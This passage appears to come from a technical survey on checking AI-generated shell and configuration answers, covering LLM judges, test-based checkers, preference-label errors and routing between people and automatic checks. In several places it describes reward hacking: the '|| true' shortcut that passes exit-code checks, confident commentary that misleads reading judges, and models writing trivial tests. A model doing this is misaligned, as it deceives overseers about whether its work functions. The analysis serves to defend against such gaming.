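| Qwen3-8B before training | 2.6 | 32 | 8 |
| Imitation only | 13.0 | 98 | 2 |
| Predicted rewards only | 11.8 | 77 | 9 |
| Both stages | 19 | 103 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 106 | 45 |

The predicted rewards clearly helped the model, even on projects it hadn't trained on. Its average successes on 96 such EnvBench projects rose from 0.2 to 5.2. The fall on Terminal-Bench, from 8 tasks to 4, seems to come from the imitation stage, which taught the model to write a whole script at once. Terminal-Bench requires it to work step by step and respond to the results.

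Even after both stages, the model set up fewer than 6% of the EnvBench projects in a typical run. The researchers expect that results from real runs would give the model more to learn from and improve it further. They didn't train a version that way, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost by using predictions instead.

### Running code, reading it, or both

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of checking the same answers, running them and reading them. A model made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 bug reports from real Python projects, and a checker then chose one attempt.

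| How the final answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| By running tests | 43.7% |
| By reading | 42.8% |
| By both | 51.0% |
| By a perfect checker | 64.4% |

Running and reading did about equally well but had different weaknesses. The checker that ran code used the project's existing tests and new ones written by a model. For most problems, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the best correct fixes from the best incorrect ones. A few tests passed wrong fixes and failed correct ones.

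The reading checker's input included the agent's running commentary as well as its final fix, and the commentary could mislead it. In one example, the checker accepted a wrong fix, relying mostly on the agent's remarks that the fix worked and handled unusual cases. But the commentary also contained useful evidence, since removing the record of the agent's work lowered the share of problems solved to 37.6%. A model trained against this kind of checker could learn to write more confident commentary, a form of the deceptive inflation described earlier.

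To combine the methods, Jain and colleagues kept only the fixes that the reading checker scored highest, then ranked them by the number of tests they passed plus their reading score. Because the reading score lies between 0 and 1, it affects this ranking only when fixes pass the same number of tests.

A model that checks answers by reading them can also learn from run results. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five, using earlier runs of the programs to determine which was correct. Guessing succeeds 32% of the time on this task. Writing out the reasoning before choosing did little for the smallest model but was essential for the largest, especially when the wrong programs passed 70 to 90% of their tests. Wrong configuration answers are often nearly correct in the same way.

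In the same experiments, training the largest checker model with DPO on pairs of good and bad verdicts was competitive with full reinforcement learning and cost less than a fifth as much.

Most of this evidence comes from competition problems and bug fixes, and models that judge code by reading it don't always transfer well to other code. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested more than 45 reward models in *Themis*, using about 8,900 pairs of code in eight programming languages. Most did considerably worse on changes from real projects than on competition programs. Transfer to installation advice is probably harder still, because the text may not show, for example, whether the user's server has the overriding SSH file.

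### How false passes add up

Suppose 40% of a model's answers work, and a checker passes 95% of the working answers and 10% of the broken ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 400 work and 380 of those pass. Another 60 of the 600 broken answers also pass. The share of passing answers that work is therefore

380/(380 + 60) = 86%

A pass from the same checker is less reliable on harder requests. If only 10% of the answers work, 95 working answers and 90 broken ones pass, so 51% of the passing answers work. A developer who measures a checker on easy installations may trust it too much on difficult ones.

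Preference pairs have a different pattern of errors. In the 40% example, 560 answers fail the check, but 20 of them work. If a developer pairs a random passing answer with a random failing one and labels the passing one as better, the preferred answer works and the other is broken about 83% of the time. The reverse happens only about 0.5% of the time. In the remaining 16% or so, both answers work or, more often, both are broken. Pairs of broken answers do harm if they teach the reward model to prefer whatever features let a broken answer pass the check.

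Training can then lower the share of passing answers that work. A model learns habits that carry over from one request to another, and a habit that reliably gets broken answers past the checker gets more reward than a real attempt that often fails. The share would stay at 86% if training instead made every passing answer more likely in the same proportion.

For example, a setup script can add `|| true` after each command, which makes Bash treat the command as successful even if it failed. A checker that checks only the exit code would pass nearly every such script. Suppose a model initially uses a shortcut like this in 2% of its answers. The shortcut never produces a working installation but passes 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass 44% of the time, as in the example above. The table shows what happens if training raises the use of the shortcut to 50%.

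| | Shortcut in 2% of answers | Shortcut in 50% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 45% | 67% |
| Answers that work | 39% | 20% |
| Passing answers that work | 83% | 28% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate would see steady progress while the answers got worse. Whether this happens depends on how easily the model finds the shortcut. The model can quickly learn a shortcut that produces a false pass on every request, but it is hard to learn one that depends on an odd coincidence on one machine.

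### Faulty tests, and people who settled the disputes

Even widely used tests contain many errors. *SWE-Cycle* cites an OpenAI audit from February 2026 in which nearly 60% of the SWE-bench Verified tests examined were flawed, often because they accepted only one way of writing the fix. It also cites *UTBoost* (2025), which found that tests with too little coverage had passed up to 28.4% of incorrect patches.

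SWE-Cycle's results suggest that models take advantage of weak checks. When six models had to set up a project, fix a bug and write tests for the fix in one session, all six wrote worse tests than when they only had to write tests. SWE-Cycle reports that models often wrote trivial tests that their own code would pass, apparently to finish sooner. Some of the decline could come from the length of the task.

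The researchers had people examine 371 cases in which scripted tests and an LLM judge disagreed, to find out which made more mistakes. The judge could read the code, run it and write new tests. People sided with the judge in 366 cases, with the script in 2, and with neither in 3. They sided with the judge in all 105 cases that involved setting up an environment.

This probably overstates the judge's accuracy. The people deciding each case saw the judge's score and reasoning, along with another language model's analysis, so their verdicts weren't independent. Still, many of the script errors were obvious on inspection. In one case, a model had installed a Java project correctly and all 108 of its tests passed, but the script scored it zero because it was written for a different build tool's output format.

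The researchers also sorted 3,267 disagreements by cause:

| What went wrong with the script | Share |
|---|---|
| It rejected valid alternatives or gave no credit for partial fixes | 36.0% |
| The testing system itself broke down | 32.8% |
| It accepted inadequate work | 27.0% |
| Other | 4.2% |

Scripts that were too strict or broke down therefore caused more than two-thirds of the disagreements. In training, such errors penalise a model for good work. For instance, a model that set up the Java project correctly would learn to set it up differently.

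Human review is too slow to correct these errors during training. At about one task an hour, one person would need more than nine 40-hour weeks to review the 371 disputes. The judge typically took about three minutes for each environment.

The judge could compare each submission with a known correct solution, which a judge of chat answers usually cannot do. Without that solution, the average score it gave code in the combined task rose from 64.3% to 82.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from its scores for reading the code, while its scores from running the code hardly changed. A judge without a reference answer therefore has more reason to run the steps.

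### What a pass leaves out

Two answers that meet a checker's condition get the same reward, however much they differ in other ways. Suppose outside visitors can't reach a user's website. One answer opens the port the site needs, while another turns off the whole firewall. A checker that tries to load the page passes both. To tell them apart, it would also have to check that the other ports are still closed.

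Side effects can be hard to anticipate. *SWE-Cycle* describes a fix for Django, a tool for building websites, that passed the test for the reported bug but broke five tests that had passed before. The grading script checked only the test for the bug, so it gave the fix full marks.

The SSH answers could have a worse side effect. If a user turns off password login before setting up a key, nobody can log in over SSH. A checker that only confirms that the server refuses passwords would count this as a success. A better checker would also try to log in with a key, but if the test machine already has one, the login would succeed and wouldn't reveal the danger to a user without a key.

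Reversibility needs a separate check. The longer SSH answer overwrites a file without backing it up, so a user who later wants the old settings back may not know what they were. A checker could save the machine's state, apply the answer, follow its instructions for undoing the change, and compare the result with the saved state.

Clarity matters more in a chat than in a terminal task, because the user has to carry out the steps. A program that extracts the commands and runs them ignores a warning to keep a second session open while changing SSH settings. Training on passes alone therefore does not reward the model for including the warning.

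Reward models that read code can learn some of these qualities, but not from pass/fail results alone. Paul and colleagues measured how often reward models chose the better of two pieces of code, as judged by different criteria. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
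| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

AceCodeRM and CodeScaler were trained on test results. AceCodeRM did no better than chance on security, and CodeScaler did much worse on security than on correctness. Themis-RM was trained on more than 350,000 pairs covering all of these criteria. Part of its lead may come from the similarity between its training data and the benchmark, because Paul and colleagues collected much of both in the same way, though from different projects.

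Many of the security pairs came from programmers' changes to real projects, and language models confirmed that each change was meant to fix a weakness. A high score therefore shows that a reward model recognises the kind of change programmers make for security. Someone still has to test the server to find out whether following an answer makes it safer.

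## Deciding which comparisons go to people and which to automatic checkers

A checker can confirm that a server refuses passwords, and a person can notice that the instructions would lock some users out, but few developers can afford to use both on every comparison. A router is a rule or model that assigns each comparison to a person, an LLM judge or an automatic checker. To be useful, it has to predict which of them will judge that comparison well enough for the price.

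### A rule for choosing

Call each way of getting a label a channel. Let c be the cost of a label from that channel, a the probability that the label is correct, and L the developer's loss from a wrong label. The developer should choose the channel with the lowest expected total,

c + L(1 - a)

The table works this out for three channels with invented figures.

| Channel | Cost | Accuracy | Total if L = $10 | Total if L = $200 |
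|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the answers | $1.50 | 0.60 | $5.50 | $81.50 |
| A person runs the answers | $20.00 | 0.93 | $20.70 | $34.00 |
| An automatic checker runs them | $3.50 | 0.90 | $4.50 | $23.50 |

The checker is the best choice in both cases. Reading is better only if L is below about $6.67, and a person running the answers is better only if L is above $550. Developers can rarely measure L, but here they only need to know which of these wide ranges it falls in.

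Where no checker exists, running the answers is better than reading them when L, the developer's loss from a wrong label, is above (20 - 1.50)/(0.93 - 0.60), or about $56. The rater's decision described earlier uses the same calculation, with the rater's reward in place of L. A rater who earns $2 for a correct label has no financial reason to run the answers, even if a wrong label costs the developer $200.

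The checker costs $3.50 per comparison. Running it costs 50 cents, and the $120 spent to build it adds $3 when spread over 40 comparisons.

Routing helps when costs, accuracies or losses vary between comparisons and the router can detect the difference beforehand. If they were the same for every comparison, one channel would always be best. Suppose L is $100 and no checker is available for the earlier collection in which raters who only read are right 90% of the time on the easy half and 20% on the misleading half.

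| Policy | Easy half | Misleading half | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | $11.50 | $81.50 | $46.50 |
| Run everything | $27.00 | $27.00 | $27.00 |
| Read the easy half and run the misleading half | $11.50 | $27.00 | $19.25 |

A perfect router would save $7.75 per comparison here compared with running everything, which is the developer's best option without a router.

### LLM judges that choose their own tools

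Findeis and colleagues built an LLM judge that decides which tools a comparison needs:

1. A language model answers questions about each answer, such as whether running code would help to assess it.
2. The system runs the tools that seem useful: a web search for factual claims, a code interpreter for programs, or a separate checker for mathematics.
3. A language model reads both answers with the tool results and picks the better one.
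4. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary LLM judge decides instead. If tools seem useful for only one of the two answers, the system chooses between the two procedures at random.

The tools helped most on 310 pairs of solutions to competition programming problems. In each pair, one solution was correct and the other was a failed attempt by GPT-4. A simple judge using GPT-3.5 picked the correct solution 31% of the time without tools and 71% with them. A stronger judge using GPT-4o improved from 38% to 72%.

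All the judges without tools did worse than a coin flip, picking the correct solution in 26 to 42% of pairs. This may be because language models tend to prefer text like their own, and GPT-4 had written every wrong solution. The pairs therefore exaggerate how badly a judge would do on a normal mixture of solutions, but they show that judging by reading can be wrong more often than right.

Tools weren't always worth adding. On easy programming tasks, where judges using GPT-4 models were already right more than 97% of the time, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. On hard arithmetic problems, the judges with tools reached only about 56% accuracy, and one judge without tools did better than all of them. On long factual answers, tools raised a simple GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 63% to 81%, but more detailed instructions alone raised it to 78%.

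The system usually chose correctly whether to use its tools. It fell back on the ordinary judge for at most 2.2% of the comparisons that the tools were designed for, and for 73.9% of the others. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 mistakes on those other comparisons and found that the system had chosen an unsuitable tool in 9. They advise developers to limit each tool to a narrow range of tasks where it is very likely to help.

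A judge also has to know how to use a tool. Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without their step-by-step procedure, and its judgements didn't noticeably improve. Xu, Chen and colleagues had a similar result with Qwen3-8B in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its accuracy at comparing programs fell from 60.8% to 54.9% when they gave it a Python interpreter. After they trained it to judge with the interpreter, its accuracy rose to about 70%.

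Their training reward also trains the judge when to use the tool. A correct verdict earns the full reward of 1 only if the output has the right format and the judge made no more than three calls to the interpreter, all without errors. Otherwise it earns 0.1. For requests about safety or general helpfulness, a judge that uses the interpreter can't earn more than 0.1. If a developer classed installation advice as general helpfulness, this reward would train the judge not to run the advice.

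### Adding checks to a preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, keep the usual reward model and add the results of checks to its score. A language model reads the user's request, along with a short description of each available check, and chooses which checks to run. One check looks for factual differences between the two answers and gathers evidence about them. The other writes and runs a Python script to test requirements such as a maximum length. The final reward is

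r = λ × r_RM + the sum of w_i × a_i over the chosen checks

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, a_i is the result of check i (between 0 and 1), and λ and w_i are weights, all of which Peng and colleagues set to 1. With GPT-4o mini doing the routing and checking, the system picked the better answer in 72.5% of comparisons, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone.

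Peng and colleagues also measured how much routing mistakes hurt results by always choosing the right check for each benchmark. The gain depended heavily on which model did the routing.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini, own routing | GPT-4o mini, correct routing | Llama 3 8B, own routing | Llama 3 8B, correct routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (chat) | 73.1% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| JudgeBench (knowledge) | 68.2% | 70.1% | 52.9% | 73.1% |
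| IFBench (following instructions) | 75.5% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 68.5% |

With correct routing, the smaller model did better than GPT-4o mini on the first two benchmarks. Its own checks were good enough, but it often failed to choose the right one.

### Choosing between people and language models

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) describes a router that sends some comparisons to people and the rest to LLM judges. Miranda and colleagues took comparisons labelled by both and trained reward models on different mixtures of the labels. They used the results to train another model to predict how well a reward model trained on a new mixture would score on a benchmark. The router searches for the mixture with the highest predicted score. The mixtures it chose produced better reward models than either kind of label alone, and human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex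 or raised moderate safety concerns.

This method doesn't require an estimate of L, because it directly measures how the labels affect the reward model. But if nobody has run any of the configuration answers in the benchmark, the router gets no signal for choosing better labels for such answers. Neither channel necessarily runs anything, so the best mixture could still consist entirely of labels based on reading alone.

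*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a three-channel system for an online retailer: a language model that answers directly, one that reasons first, and a person. The router sends a case to a person when it expects both automatic channels to be unreliable, and the human labels help improve the system. Treating those labels as correct, as the design does, may be reasonable for product listings, but it would be a mistake for installation guides if the reviewers only read them.

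To build *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues used the reward model's mistakes to decide where to get more labels. They tested the model on comparisons that people had carefully labelled and recorded the probability p it gave to the human choice. If p was 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar comparisons from a large unchecked pool. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 - p), rounded up, so a p of 0.6 led to four comparisons and a p of 0.9 to one. LLM judges then labelled the new comparisons, guided by similar examples with human labels.

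In a test of one round, human filtering of the new comparisons improved the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while filtering with LLM judges alone improved it by only 0.1.

Liu and colleagues had LLM judges re-examine labels in the largest part of the collection only when the current reward model disagreed with them. This saves a lot of work but could miss the typical error in configuration labels. If the original rater and the reward model both prefer a neat but broken answer, the LLM judges don't re-examine the comparison.

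### Which proposals cover commands or configuration

None of these routers has a channel for testing shell commands, installations or system settings.

| Proposal | What the router chooses between | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | An ordinary LLM judge, web search, a code interpreter and a mathematics checker | Facts, programming problems, mathematics and general chat |
| Peng and colleagues | A factual check and a check of stated requirements | Chat, knowledge questions and instructions with constraints |
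| Miranda and colleagues | People and LLM judges | General requests |
| *The Differential Reasoning Router* | Two kinds of LLM answer and human review | Labels for an online retailer |

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) covers Bash commands for repairing computer systems after a failure, but it describes a judge, not a router. In one of its methods, a language model describes what the request asks for and what the command does, then checks whether the descriptions match. In the other, the model translates the command into a statement of its logic and checks whether this covers the request. A router could use this judge as an automatic checker for one-line commands. The judge would probably accept the earlier `find` command, though, because a description of what the command does would match the request without mentioning how the machine records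 access times.

Extending Findeis and colleagues' design to configuration would require a tool that starts a suitable machine and follows the steps. The router would then have to choose the machine as well as the tool, because both SSH answers appear to work on an Ubuntu cloud image.

### Splitting one comparison

A developer doesn't have to give the whole comparison to one channel. The checker can find out whether each answer works, and people can judge what it doesn't measure, such as clarity and safety. The procedure could be:

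1. Run each answer on its own copy of a suitable machine.
2. If exactly one works, prefer it, unless a person finds that it does something dangerous.
3. If both work, ask a person which is clearer and safer.
4. If neither works, record both failures and leave the pair out of the preference data.

If each answer works with probability 0.4, independently of the other, then exactly one works in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, both work in 16%, and neither works in 36%. A checker alone can therefore settle about half of the pairs.

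At the invented prices, checking 100 pairs costs $350. People then read the 48 pairs with one working answer and the 16 with two, which costs another $96. The developer gets 64 usable labels for $446, or about $7 each, compared with $20 for each pair that a person runs. The readers also no longer have to guess which answer works, so they can judge the answers on what they can see.

The 48% is probably too high, because two answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose each answer works with probability 0.7 on half the requests and 0.1 on the other half. The average is still 0.4, but exactly one answer works in only 30% of pairs. Both work in 25%, and neither works in 45%.

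Evidence from mathematics suggests that this effect can be large. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model answer each of 24,998 problems eight times. For about 65% of the problems, the checker gave all eight answers the same verdict. If every problem had been equally hard, this would have happened for only 9 to 10% of them. A developer could get more mixed pairs by sampling several answers to each request and pairing one that works with one that doesn't, but this won't help with requests on which the model always fails.

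Checker errors also reduce the number of pairs that are really settled. With the error rates in the earlier example, only about 84% of the independent pairs in which exactly one answer passes would contain one working and one broken answer.

The person's power to overrule the checker matters when the answer that works also does harm. If that answer turns off the whole firewall, as in the earlier website example, leaving out the pair is safer than rewarding either answer.

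### Comparisons sent to the wrong channel

A router can mistakenly send a misleading comparison to someone who only reads it. In the example with L at $100, this mistake costs an extra $54.50, while running an easy comparison unnecessarily costs an extra $15.50. If the router misjudges a share m of each half, the average total is 19.25 + 35m dollars. At 10% it is $22.75, which is still less than the cost of running every comparison. Above about 22%, the developer would save money by running every comparison instead of using the router.

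Because the two mistakes have different costs, the router should have someone run the answers whenever the chance that the comparison is misleading is above 15.50/(15.50 + 54.50), or about 22%. Running the answers can therefore be worthwhile even if the comparison is probably easy.

Readers could help route comparisons by marking the ones they can't judge without running the instructions, as suggested earlier, but they won't mark those they wrongly feel sure about. For example, a reader who has never heard of the overriding SSH file wouldn't know to mark a comparison that depends on it.

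Developers can look for these mistakes by running a random sample of the comparisons that the router sent to readers. Running 5% of them would add $1 to the average cost per comparison. With 1,000 comparisons, developers would run 50, enough to estimate the readers' accuracy to within about 14 percentage points. That would easily distinguish 90% accuracy from 20%, but they would need a separate sample for each kind of request, since an overall average can hide a kind that readers nearly always get wrong.

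Routing mistakes can also affect many labels at once. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on different answers to the same problem, so eight answers carried about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers. Some of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems. Still, if a router sends a request to a checker that misinterprets it, sampling more answers to that request won't average out the mistake.

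### When only the easy requests have checkers

Developers build checkers where it is easy, so one-line commands and common installations may have them, while company mail servers and sign-in rules don't. A router could therefore improve the labels that were already fairly good and leave the worst ones to readers.

This depends on what the developer does with the money saved. Suppose 700 of 1,000 comparisons have a checker and 300 don't.

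| Policy | Cost | Average accuracy | Accuracy without a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | $1,500 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Checkers for 700, people read 300 | $2,900 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Checkers for 700, people run 300 | $8,450 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| People run everything | $20,000 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The second policy greatly increases average accuracy but does not improve the labels for mail servers, so a developer who reports only the average would hide this problem. The third policy improves the labels for both groups and costs less than half as much as running everything by hand.

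The $20 price may be too low for the 300 difficult comparisons, since running them could require a paid licence, an administrator's account or several machines. If running one costs $200, running it is better than reading it only when L is above about $600. The developer could leave comparisons below that level out of the training data, or ask people to judge only the clarity of the instructions and record that the labels cover only clarity.

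### Labels on different scales

A checker returns pass or fail, a reward model returns a number with no fixed range, and a person chooses between two answers. Adding these results together can let style outweigh correctness. Suppose a reward model gives a polished but broken answer 3.2 and a plain working one 1.5. If all weights are 1, as in Peng and colleagues' system, passing a check raises the working answer to 2.5, so the broken one still scores higher.

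A larger weight would fix this example, but the right weight depends on the reward model's range. A simpler solution is to compare the answers by whether they work and use the preference score only to break ties. Peng and colleagues suggest that the weights could also vary with the request, but leave this to future work.

Liu and colleagues asked people and language models to choose between two answers rather than give numerical scores, because they thought it impractical to hold both to one scoring standard. The resulting labels have the same form but aren't necessarily equally reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labels that are right 90% of the time give the working answer a lead of 2.20, while those that are right 60% of the time give it only 0.41. The reward model would then learn a weak preference for working mail servers and a strong one for working shell commands, just because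 different channels had labelled them.

The developer can correct for this if each label comes with a record of its channel. If a channel is right with probability a, and s is the probability that answer A is really better, then the channel chooses A with probability

(1 - a) + (2a - 1)s

For a channel with an accuracy of 0.60, this is 0.40 + 0.20s. Fitting a reward model with this formula accounts for the many wrong labels expected from readers, so they aren't treated as evidence that the answers are close in quality. However, the formula assumes that errors are random. If readers consistently prefer neat but broken answers, the developer needs better labels for those comparisons.

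### Whether a router beats a fixed choice

A router can look successful because it makes fewer calls than a system that uses every checker, even when one well-chosen checker would have done just as well. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RouteAudit* with 1,319 school mathematics problems. For each problem, they used up to three LLM checks to choose between a small model's answer and a larger model's answer. The small model could rate its own answer, the larger model could rate its own, and the larger model could compare the two.

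That comparison alone was about 90% accurate, the same as using all the checks, and needed only a third to a half as many calls. Hu and colleagues then trained 480 routers to choose checks for each problem. At the main price they studied, none of the six router types beat the best fixed choice. Some routers from earlier runs had been 4 to 17 percentage points less accurate than a fixed pair of checks, mainly because they relied too heavily on the small model's rating of itself.

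The result doesn't rule out a benefit from routing, because the statistical test had only a 44% chance of detecting a true improvement of 3 percentage points. Hu and colleagues estimate that a perfect router might gain as much as 3.4 to 4.5 points, but they haven't confirmed how reliable that upper limit is.

The checks were also unusually similar. All three examined the same two answers, two of them used the same model, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.88. Hu and colleagues didn't test a check that runs a program. Reading a configuration answer and running it should produce less similar errors, because a tidy layout can mislead a reader but doesn't affect whether a server accepts a password. Routing could therefore help more, provided the router can predict when the reader will be misled.

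Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, did include a checker that runs tests. Their method uses a small set of labelled examples to choose judges:

1. Run every available judge and checker on the examples.
2. Add the one that most improves predictions on examples held back for this purpose, after allowing for its cost.
3. Keep adding judges until none brings enough improvement.
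4. Repeat the process for each kind of example, to find judges that are useful only there.
5. Measure the final selection on examples that played no part in choosing it.

On short Python programs, the selected judges were right 99.0% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best single judge and 96.2% for a panel of every judge. The selected judges cost about a quarter as much as the full panel. On mathematics and some general comparisons, the full panel gave better predictions.

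This is weaker evidence for routing comparisons to checkers than it first appears. Zhu and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each LLM judge call and 0.1 to each checker call, and report an average of 1.70 calls per program, with a total cost of 1.52. That works out to 1.5 calls to LLM judges and only 0.2 to the checker. A fixed panel of similar size, chosen without this method, was nearly as good, with an average squared error of 0.0117 compared with 0.0097 for the method.

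Xin's study also includes a router that chooses a checker for mathematical answers according to their form, such as a fraction or a square root. The router covered only 55.6% of the answers and was right on 97.1% of those. A simple text comparison covered all the answers and was right on 89.5%. Xin doesn't report how the text comparison did on the answers the router covered, so these figures don't show which is better.

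Xin also used the same human labels to choose the best checker for each form and to score the router. This favours the router, because a checker that scored well on those labels by chance is more likely to be chosen. The effect is probably small for forms with 900 labelled answers, but in the smallest group, with 136, chance could easily shift a checker's measured accuracy by 3 percentage points. Setting aside some labels for the final test, as Zhu and colleagues did, would remove the advantage.

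For configuration answers, a developer could first have people both read and run 300 comparisons of different kinds, then calculate how much a perfect router would save over the best fixed choice. This trial would cost $6,450 at the invented prices. In the mixed collection with L at $100, a router that misjudges 10% of comparisons saves $4.25 per comparison, so the trial would pay for itself after about 1,500 comparisons. A developer with only a few hundred comparisons to label would do better to run them all.
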